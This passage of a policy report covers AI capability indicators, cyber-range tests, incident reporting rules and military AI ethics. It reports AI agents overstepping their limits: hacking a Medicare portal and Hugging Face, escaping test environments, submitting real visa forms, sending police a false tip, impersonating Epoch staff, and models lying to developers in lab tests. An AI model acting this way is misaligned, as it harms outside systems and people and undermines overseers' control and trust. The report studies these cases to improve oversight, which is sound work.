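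| Respond when | Real threats caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Net benefit if a response averts 20 | Net benefit if a response averts 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, used alone, goes off | 18 | 98 | 244 | 3,484 |
| Both alarms go off | 16.2 | 9.8 | 298 | 3,214 |
| Either alarm goes off | 19.8 | 186.2 | 190 | 3,754 |

Waiting for both alarms is best for the smaller loss, and responding to either is best for the larger one. Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low bar for canaries because they would rather overspend on false positives than miss something important. The arithmetic supports this for very severe threats, provided the response stays cheap. Independent alarms are hard to achieve in practice. Two tests on the same simulated network share its flaws, so a second alarm from that network adds less evidence than the table shows.

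### Why people stop responding

All these calculations assume that officials respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. With the single alarm, the chance that its first three warnings are all false is about 60%. Warnings would come roughly every two years, so an official could easily spend six years responding to nothing. The next response would probably be slower and smaller. Once it averts less than about 6.4 of the possible 20, it is no longer worth its cost, and ignoring the alarm is reasonable.

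Israel's experience in 1973 shows how this can happen. In May, Israel partly mobilised because its chief of staff feared an Egyptian attack, although military intelligence thought war unlikely. No attack came, and the sceptics looked right. In October, Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered again, but the government ordered full mobilisation only on the morning of the attack. The May alarm also shows why false alarms are hard to count. A warning can look mistaken because the response to it deterred an attacker or fixed a weakness in time.

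In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued from such cases that intelligence failures are inevitable, and that the worst errors come most often from the leaders who receive warnings and seldom from the people who collect information. Reforms tend to replace one error with another. If analysts warn sooner to avoid a second Pearl Harbor, they produce more false alarms and their readers stop paying attention.

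Pearl Harbor also shows the danger of a warning with no agreed response. According to Roberta Wohlstetter's history, Washington told the Army commander in Hawaii ten days before the attack that hostile action was possible at any moment. He assumed this meant sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could protect them, which made them easier to bomb. He reported that he was on alert against sabotage, and nobody in Washington corrected him.

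Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning in US intelligence for decades, argued in *Anticipating Surprise* that a warning is a judgement about probability, and that analysts haven't delivered it until policymakers know they have been warned. By her standard, an AI laboratory does not give a warning just by publishing an alarming test score in a long technical report.

Governments can reduce the damage from false alarms by responding in stages. An early alarm might lead only to more testing and a call to the companies concerned, with expensive measures held back until a second indicator also shows a problem. Governments can also publish the expected error rate beforehand. Ministers who know that five alarms in six will be false have less reason to feel misled if the first three are false.

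### How much notice the cyber ranges gave

The AI Security Institute's simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, are a good test of an AI indicator because the institute published results as models improved. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that in April 2026 the model completed a range called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

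The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had beaten The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Testing only when a company releases a new model would have missed this improvement.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no attack route planted by AISI. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes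 All 12 Tests* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

Anyone who treated the April result as the warning had less than eight months before AI could beat a much stronger network, Zero Energy. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer".

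Success on Zero Energy came with almost no warning. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, and the two newer ones succeeded every time. A pass-or-fail indicator can jump like this even if the underlying skill improves steadily, so the number of steps a model completes is a better measure to watch. On The Last Ones, for example, several models got part of the way through before any model finished.

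Tests that sort tasks by difficulty can also reveal gradual progress. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports these success rates on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These are large gains, but officials following them would have seen a model go from doing some of the work to doing more of it. The difficulty labels call for some caution because both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so a threshold set at "hard" would not be stricter than one set at "medium".

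Indicators can also stop working when models get too good for them. AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks had only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate how long a task the best models can handle. A government that relies on such a test has to pay for its replacement before models reach the top of the scale.

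Companies have until criminals get similar abilities without safeguards to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two weeks before AISI published. The UK's 2026 scenario report gives an overall gap of about three months between closed and open-weight models. If the gap is the same for hacking, companies have until around February 2027, or less time if the count starts from the earlier GPT-6 Astra. That is enough time to install security updates and restrict access to important systems, but not to replace old equipment throughout a hospital or a power company.

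The NCSC did react quickly. It told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had given similar advice in April, when it urged companies to apply updates, control access and keep thorough logs. Advice takes little effort to give and suits an uncertain warning. But unless somebody checks whether hospitals and water companies followed the April advice, officials can't know whether the early warning helped.

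### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises in advance to take a specific action if a model reaches a specific capability threshold. People who disagree about whether a model will ever reach the threshold can still agree on the action, and the commitment requires little of the developer until then. Anthropic published an early policy of this kind in 2023, and other developers followed.

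OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model crosses it if it can independently build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a complete attack on a difficult target from only a high-level goal. OODA Loop, a security news site, reports that OpenAI judged Astra to be the first model to reach this level, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

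OpenAI then added safeguards. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors risky accounts and restricts them further, so the true chance could be much lower. The commitment led OpenAI to act, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, and chose what to do.

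In this case the developer declared the threshold crossed, and some outside evidence supports that judgement. In the AI Security Institute's tests, both Astra models broke into Zero Energy without human help, which resembles the second part of OpenAI's definition. A sceptic could object that Zero Energy is one simulated network, whereas the first part of the definition requires many real systems, and that GPT-6 Astra failed Irregular's Elite tasks. "Many" is open to interpretation, and a company that wanted to avoid the extra safeguards could have used that vagueness to argue that its model was still below the threshold.

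Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, and how some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking tests. That is a fair objection to the idea that Mythos was unique, but it doesn't show that Mythos was safe, because both models might have been dangerous.

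Some of these arguments are about how often a model must succeed to count as capable. In April, Mythos completed The Last Ones in 30% of attempts, so one official could say that it was able to do the task and another that it usually failed. That rate is enough for an attacker who can try again, because five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. A threshold for hacking should therefore count occasional successes, unless a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

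A government could prevent many of these disputes by writing the threshold in more detail. It could write, for example, "If any model completes the range at least once in ten attempts with its safeguards off, AISI declares the threshold crossed within two days, and the NCSC briefs power and water companies within a week." The rule should also state what happens if the developer objects. The briefing could go ahead during the dispute with little harm, but a ban on the model's release would need a quick and independent appeal.

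### Waiting for a warning shot

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt frontier AI development, argue against relying on a small disaster to settle these debates. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that most people paid little attention. Each later attempt is a little more competent but less newsworthy. They also think a superintelligent AI would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that gives people a second chance, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system. Companies could then blame that system's limitations and propose a smarter one as the remedy.

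Their argument is strongest for loss of control, where even the paper proposing the seven indicators can't specify which incident should trigger a response. It fits hacking less well. Within eight months of the first success on The Last Ones, AISI had built harder tests, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and the NCSC had told organisations to reassess their defences. But hacking was already a familiar crime, with agencies and budgets for dealing with it.

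If Anyone Builds It also gives two examples of how governments respond to a shock. Covid-19 might have started with a laboratory leak, yet governments did little afterwards to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq were able to go to war, although Iraq had not carried out the attacks. If governments respond to a serious AI incident in the second way, their response will depend heavily on which proposals officials have already drafted, and they may adopt one that has little to do with the cause.

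## How warnings from AI companies reach governments

An indicator is useful only if somebody in government sees it. AISI can follow hacking ability for itself because it runs the tests. For much else officials depend on the companies, which are the first to learn what an unreleased model can do and what their AI agents did overnight. A reporting system is the set of rules and channels that gets this knowledge to officials. Its designers have to settle six things:

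- who must report
- what triggers a report
- the deadline, and when the clock starts
- who receives the reports and sorts them
- who hears next
- what protects the reporter, for example from a fine or the loss of trade secrets

An incident or an AI capability can trigger a warning. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm" to people, property or the environment. This includes near misses, such as an agent that tries to break into a hospital's network and fails. A developer can report a capability even earlier, when testing shows that a model can do something dangerous but nobody has yet misused it.

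### The 2024 clearinghouse proposal

Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, asked the US Congress to set up a clearinghouse for reports on dangerous AI capabilities. They drew on software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes once there is a fix. "Finders", such as company staff and outside testers, would report to a "coordinator", which would sort the reports and pass them to "defenders" who could act on them.

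Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report the results of its tests for dual-use AI capabilities, which could threaten national security but may also help defenders. It would also describe how it had tested the model and what safeguards it planned. Other developers could report voluntarily. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before the news became public.

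The reports would go to a new office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. That office would pass each report to a working group for that type of threat, led by the agency that knew most about it. A finding about nuclear weapons, for instance, would go to a group led by the Department of Energy. If hundreds or thousands of lives were at risk, the president and the National Security Council would take over coordination.

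The proposal excluded model architecture, training data and training methods from the reports because thieves could use them to develop a competing system. It also suggested antitrust protection for companies that share safety information with one another.

The office would cost $8 million a year and employ 15 people to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each person would handle a little over one report a week. Because $8 million is small next to the cost of a serious attack, the office would be worth funding even if the probability of harm were low. Kraprayoon and colleagues accepted that the models of 2024 gave no immediate cause for concern, but they wanted a small office that could grow if the evidence changed.

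The proposal let officials change the reporting threshold, for example by lowering it to 10^25 operations if better algorithms allowed developers to train more capable models with less computing power. The legal basis for reporting was insecure. Some companies already had to report test results under an executive order by President Biden, which the proposal warned the next administration might overturn. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with a law.

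### What the United States has instead

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to write a framework for testing frontier models before release. Under the order, developers may submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the process is not a licence or a mandatory clearance. Companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

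According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even the companies work largely from memory of the framework, because officials showed them the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. People familiar with the talks told Axios that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who in government reviews them. One described its definition of a frontier model as roughly "you know what I mean". The framework has no process for reporting incidents publicly.

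A voluntary framework can still influence companies, because the government has other ways to press them. In June it used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, and it worked with the company on their security before allowing them back. This gives developers a reason to volunteer their next models for testing. But they have no published rule that sets out what would satisfy officials, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat all developers alike.

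In late September the leaders of Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, and an executive order of 29 September directs agencies to use it. The accord endorses outside auditors and precautions against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by AI models. Trump called it "morally binding". Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the accord is one page long and has no penalties or timetable, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

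CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced the body on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research, and Scott Kupor, the head of federal personnel. It has no statutory authority or budget. The incidents of the summer gave it its first task, but that does not show whether AI incidents or earlier foresight led Trump to create it.

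The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The members discussed no new laws or rules, but they warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

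The United States has chosen a recipient and is designing the channel, but no statute sets a trigger, a deadline or a penalty. The choice of recipient is also awkward, because Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments. If either company reports an escape to the Force, it is telling someone who is investigating it. The 2024 proposal had listed the US AI Safety Institute as an alternative home for the clearinghouse, partly because the institute was not a regulator and companies might speak to it more freely.

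### A definition of losing control

The day after the Force first met, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) contains the clearest official definition so far of what a company should report. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator had set, even if no outsider is harmed. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

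The definition gives clear answers in some cases that look similar:

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent researching medical spending hacks a government website | Yes | Nobody told it to |
| An agent can't load a practice visa form, so it submits the real one | Yes | It left the task it was given |
| A criminal tricks a model into attacking a company | No | An adversary gave the instruction |
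| A model finds a weakness in widely used encryption during a test of that ability | No | It did what the researchers asked |

The first two really happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the visa case, in which an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete applications on a live State Department website in May and August 2026. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

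The encryption case was probably the most serious warning that AI companies gave any government in 2026. A reporting system that covered only incidents would not have required that warning. The 2024 proposal would have covered it better, because it would have required developers to submit results from tests of dangerous AI capabilities even if nothing had gone wrong.

The voluntary practices also leave the severity scale for later work. Without one, a company can't tell whether to alert the federal government the same night an agent opens a forbidden file or include the incident in a quarterly summary. In November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed sharing incident information among its areas for future work.

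### What the laws require

Several binding rules do exist. This comparison follows Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*:

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially California's critical safety incident | 72 hours | No, from the start of 2027 |
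| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially California's critical safety incident | 72 hours | No, from the start of 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Serious incident, such as death, disrupted critical infrastructure or serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" | Yes |

The American laws apply to frontier developers, and the EU rule to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. What triggers a report matters more than the deadlines, which look strict. Under SB 53, an AI system that escapes its developer's control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody was hurt, and California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that threshold. New York and Illinois will give companies 12 fewer days to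 report, but they use much the same definition, so they would have received no more reports of the 2026 breakouts than California did.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face hack. The office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The hack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, but the European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court might disagree.

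A high threshold is reasonable because California has only just started to receive reports and is still working out how to sort them. A new office that received a report of every odd thing an agent did might miss the one that mattered. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors, describes SB 53 as a first step and a way to produce evidence for later laws. But that purpose is harder to meet if the best-known incidents of the law's first year fall outside it.

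GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use. The second change is more urgent because earlier proposals, including *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), were designed for deployed models, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal were still internal to OpenAI.

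Reporting near misses would add much more work. If it raised the number of reports to the 2024 clearinghouse from 1,000 a year to 10,000, each of its 15 staff would have about 667 to read, or nearly three every working day, and little time to investigate any of them. Companies could send near misses as short entries in a standard format, with a full report only for the serious ones. Officials could then count how often a safeguard fails without reading 10,000 full reports.

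### How long notice took

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November make it possible to follow one warning almost day by day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

1. On 19 June an OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data.
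2. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review that covered billions of training and test runs.
3. On 10 September, at 2.42 in the morning, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
4. At 2.12 the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later, the agency's security staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
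5. On 15 September they confirmed that the flaw was real.
6. Nine days after the email, the news had reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The Australian government's leaders learned of the incident 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and at least 29 more to report it, and the government then took nine days to tell its leaders. The flaw stayed in the portal for at least 83 days, during which anyone else could have found it. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

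A 72-hour deadline that started when OpenAI recorded the incident would have shortened the delay by about 26 days, and California's 15-day deadline would have shortened it by about 14. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and for the company's handling of its response, and Fischer and Presta report that the company admitted it should have shared early findings before it finished its investigation. A company needs some time to check, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time too, but it can send a short notice on the first day and correct it later.

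In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay of roughly two months, but a reporting deadline could have shortened it by a week or two at most, because almost all of it passed before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

Faster discovery therefore matters at least as much as faster reporting. Companies could monitor their agents in real time, which is one of the federal practices, instead of searching the logs months later. They could also make it easy for outsiders to complain. A police force that receives a strange tip can't report an AI incident if it doesn't know that an AI wrote the tip, so GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it.

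For the encryption weaknesses, outsiders can't measure the delay at all. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "in recent months" and had "promptly reported" them to the US government. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the companies won't publish exact dates for the discoveries, so the delay could have been two days or six weeks.

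The warning clearly reached people who could act on it before it reached the public. Federal agencies announced on 2 December that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and the National Security Agency told operators of sensitive systems to switch to newer encryption standards. This matched the 2024 proposal, in which a finder reports to a government recipient and defenders hear early, although no law required it. The two companies also had strong reasons to report, because the same encryption protects their own systems.

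### Must companies report, or may they?

The case for voluntary reporting is that companies sometimes disclose more than any law would require. In October 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers that didn't exist. They probed for hidden pages, tried to attack the database and posed as Epoch staff. Both organisations published detailed accounts, though no regulator required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each knew the other would publish, and that this did more than any bill to set standards. He compares it with the ship insurers who kept safety records decades before governments regulated shipping.

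That pressure works when two parties know about an incident and either can reveal it, but it works badly when only the company knows. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying AI capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute found it unclear how the companies use this agreement. It could help one developer fix a fault that another has discovered, but a hospital or power company would still depend on somebody choosing to pass the warning on.

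Voluntary reports can also mislead people about which companies are safe. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents in a year. One monitors its agents closely, finds 15 incidents and publishes them all. The other barely monitors its agents, finds two and publishes both. The second company appears far safer, and investors and customers may reward it. A legal duty to report whatever a company discovers would not correct this, because the second company has reported everything it discovered. The law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep records that outsiders can inspect.

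Compelling companies to report also has a drawback, which Hoefer describes. The most useful report sets out what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short, but this is also the information that would most help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company under a strict duty to report may therefore let its lawyers draft the shortest document that satisfies the law.

The problem can be put in numbers. A company has found an incident that nobody else knows about. If it reports, it expects legal costs of $10 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that the story comes out anyway, at a cost of $30 million. Silence costs it 0.2 × 30 = $6 million on average, so it stays silent. The government could change the result in any of three ways:

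- raise the cost of being caught above $50 million
- raise the chance of being caught above one in three
- bring the cost of reporting below $6 million

In October, the Super Intelligence Force threatened companies that were slow to report. On 12 November, its officials recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report more. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this to an administration official who asked not to be named, and calls the recommendation a turnaround.

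The recommendation may help, but it has gaps. It is advice to federal agencies, so it doesn't bind state attorneys general or stop victims from suing. It is also temporary, and a careful company would want to know whether an incident it reports in the eleventh month stays protected in the thirteenth. On the other hand, a generous rule could let a company escape the consequences of serious negligence by confessing to it.

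Aviation has a narrower arrangement that avoids much of this. American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator then waives penalties for most such violations. The arrangement does not cover accidents or crimes. In an AI version, companies could report near misses to a body that can't punish anyone, while remaining fully liable for harm they cause. GovAI recommends piloting a safe harbour for candid, early reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had already proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

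Combining mandatory reporting with protection for those who report seems most sensible. A company that has lost control of an agent on somebody else's network has a strong motive to delay, so it should be required to report such cases by a short deadline. Protection is more useful for near misses, which are harmless and which a government would otherwise never hear about.

However, reporting duties on frontier developers will not cover every case. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could drive a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer might learn of it from the news. The first useful report would come from a victim or an independent researcher, so Matias and Zhang also call for independent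 reporting.

### Secrecy and its costs

The companies that found the encryption weaknesses have not named any algorithm and will not publish their methods. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they have also restricted access to the research. Publishing would have given attackers a method before defenders could change their systems. Defenders do not need the method to protect themselves, because whichever algorithm is weak, the advice is to move to the newer standards, which rest on different mathematics.

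Secrecy of this kind gives others only limited time to act. Both companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, which could be almost seven months after the announcement, and a ministry with old equipment will probably need longer. The companies also note in their statement that such research is not confined to American companies. If a foreign laboratory finds the same weaknesses in the spring, the secrecy will have protected few besides those who moved quickly.

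Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. On 2 December three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency alone, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The two statements can be consistent, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers lacked the details to judge. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The agencies could have avoided some of this without weakening security by publishing one notice that stated who should act and by when.

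Governments sometimes need to warn people they can't reach through private channels. The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a public warning in June 2026. A clearinghouse can brief a few dozen agencies and large companies, but a town's water company will probably hear only public warnings. Attackers hear them too, so a public warning is more useful when it describes a defence than when it describes an attack.

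Secrecy is much harder to justify for rules than for flaws. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the testing framework, saying "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials might have reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train for published tests and rival states could learn from them what Washington fears. That reasoning doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers or whom a company should call, because attackers gain nothing from knowing either.

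### Warnings that cross borders

The Medicare case involved an American company and an Australian victim. Under the laws in the table, a company would report to California, New York or Illinois, and under the EU rule it would report to Brussels. Even if the breach had met one of their definitions, the report would not have gone directly to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal. The agency would still have relied on OpenAI to write to it, or on a foreign official to forward the news.

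OpenAI has since offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such events, and the Australian government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a broader effort at a meeting of leaders on 28 October. He called for an international pilot for incident reporting so that countries and companies could learn from one another's failures, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

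A pilot could begin with just a list of contacts, naming one office in each country that answers at any hour and knows whom to tell next. In September, such a list would have saved the Australians the 36 hours the email waited in the inbox and perhaps most of the following week, but it would not have shortened the 83 days before the email arrived.

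## Dialogue between AI developers, military planners and ethicists

An incident report tells officials what an AI system did. It doesn't settle what the armed forces may ask the system to do, or who may refuse. Three groups have to argue that out, and each knows things that the others don't:

- Developers know how a model behaves, where it fails and roughly what the next one will do. They rarely see how a military customer uses it.
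- Military planners know what an operation demands and what it costs if a tool stops working halfway through. They can't see inside the model.
- Ethicists know the arguments about responsibility and justified force, and they ask about people who aren't in the room, such as civilians near a target. They usually have access to neither the model nor the operation.

### Three reasons to talk

AI developers, military planners and ethicists meet to share information, to agree on rules, and to argue about whether a use of AI is acceptable at all. They often confuse these purposes.

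Suppose an army wants a model to find enemy vehicles in drone video, and the model mistakes one ambulance in 200 for a military truck. The developer shares this error rate, and the officers reply that dust will raise it. Both sides then agree that an officer must check every target. An ethicist may still ask whether software should nominate people to be killed at all, which can't be settled by lowering the error rate or making the check stricter.

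Each purpose of the dialogue needs a different kind of meeting. Developers will describe a model's faults in a small closed meeting, but not in front of competitors. Negotiating rules requires a draft to edit and participants who can commit their own side. Debating whether AI should be put to a particular use requires an audience and participants who lose nothing by opposing it. If officials hold that debate in a closed technical meeting, most of the people present will already have decided to take part in the work.

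### The Pentagon's principles

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used the company's AI to analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Soon afterwards the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory body, for ethical principles on AI. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) describes 15 months of private deliberation and public meetings. The U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* lists AI experts, current and former defence leaders and the American public among those the board consulted.

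In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* set out five qualities for military AI:

- Responsible: people exercise judgement and answer for the system.
- Equitable: the department takes steps against unintended bias that would harm people.
- Traceable: engineers understand how the system works and can audit it.
- Reliable: the system has a defined use, and engineers have tested it for that use.
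- Governable: people can switch the system off if it behaves in ways nobody intended.

The US Department of Defense adopted the Defense Innovation Board's AI principles in February 2020, with small but significant changes. According to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019), the board had made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems. The adopted version makes them responsible only for development, deployment and use. The board had also asked the department to avoid unintended bias, but the department promised to minimise it.

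This process produced agreement on rules quickly, and the department adopted a text within four months of receiving it. But it was poorly suited to challenging particular uses of AI, because Mattis had asked how the military should use AI and the board therefore had little reason to name uses that the military should give up.

The board's members were technology leaders and academics, and its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, he said at the launch that he was very proud of the Pentagon's new Joint AI Center, which the board had helped to suggest and promote. The same advisers had therefore encouraged the military to adopt AI and written the ethical principles for its use. This is a reason to look elsewhere for objections to the principles, though it doesn't make them bad, because anyone who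 wants soldiers to use AI also wants them to be able to trust it.

The principles didn't bind later secretaries either. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use", in a memorandum section subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), led to the dispute with Anthropic described below.

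### The REAIM summits

Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended the first, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Each summit has ended with a non-binding text that states can endorse.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
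|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The figure for The Hague comes from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Reuters counted more than 60, in the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* reports that 96 countries sent representatives to Seoul and that 30 of them, including China, declined to endorse the text. Russia has endorsed none of the three.

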